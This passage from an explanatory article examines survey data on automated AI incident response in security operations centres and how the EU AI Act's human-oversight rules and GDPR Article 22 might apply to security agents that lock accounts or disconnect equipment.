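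None of these answers shows how many organisations let software isolate a laptop but not a server. "Partly" automated response could mean quarantining emails or disabling administrators' accounts. The questions also differ too much for the 13, 7 and 14 per cent to be estimates of the same thing.

Fully automated response became slightly less common in Lemon's survey, falling from 16 to 13 per cent in a year. Lemon suggests that the likely reason is caution about false positives, but with roughly 300 respondents, a change that small could be chance. The share of organisations that typically responded within seconds also fell, from 8 to 3 per cent. Full automation was most common in large enterprises, and most organisations with none were smaller, which fits the Australian warning about immature environments.

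In Bromiley's survey, 49 per cent of respondents trusted AI to classify threats without human interaction and 37 per cent trusted it with incident response, but only 30 per cent trusted it to confirm that a threat is real. That order is strange, because a good response depends on first judging correctly whether there is a threat. About two-thirds said AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Everyone surveyed worked for an organisation that was using AI or planned to, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI investigation software.

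In Darktrace's survey, 18 per cent of security chiefs said AI could take some actions alone in their SOC, compared with 9 per cent of threat analysts. Darktrace attributes the difference to executives overestimating what their teams have deployed. Analysts might also be unaware of some automatic actions, or the two groups might work for different companies.

### Does European law require a person?

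Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most of these systems, they do not have to approve every action beforehand, so a person on the loop could meet the requirement.

Most SOC software probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The closest high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, but the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the European Commission's help desk for the Act, lists an AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks as not high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's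 summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the category applies only if a government has designated the operator a "critical entity".

However, the Commission's example does not cover an agent that could disconnect a pump's controller, because the example's system only alerts staff and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. Under the amended definition published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a component counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its purpose. A water company that gives a security agent this power should get legal advice rather than rely on the cybersecurity exclusion.

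Another possible exception is software that scores employees' behaviour to find insiders who steal data. The law firm Cooley lists systems used in employment decisions as high-risk, so using those scores to discipline or dismiss people could bring the software within the Act.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

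Data protection law already applies and could matter more for actions on accounts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

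Locking an accounts clerk out for an hour is unlikely to count as significant. A week-long lockout from the app that assigns a delivery driver paid work might, and so might cutting a bank's customer off from their money. Adding an approval step would not necessarily make the decision a human one, since a manager who taps "approve" without reading has arguably left it to the software. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In practice, an automatic lockout notice should tell the user how to reach someone with the authority to reverse the lockout, including at night.
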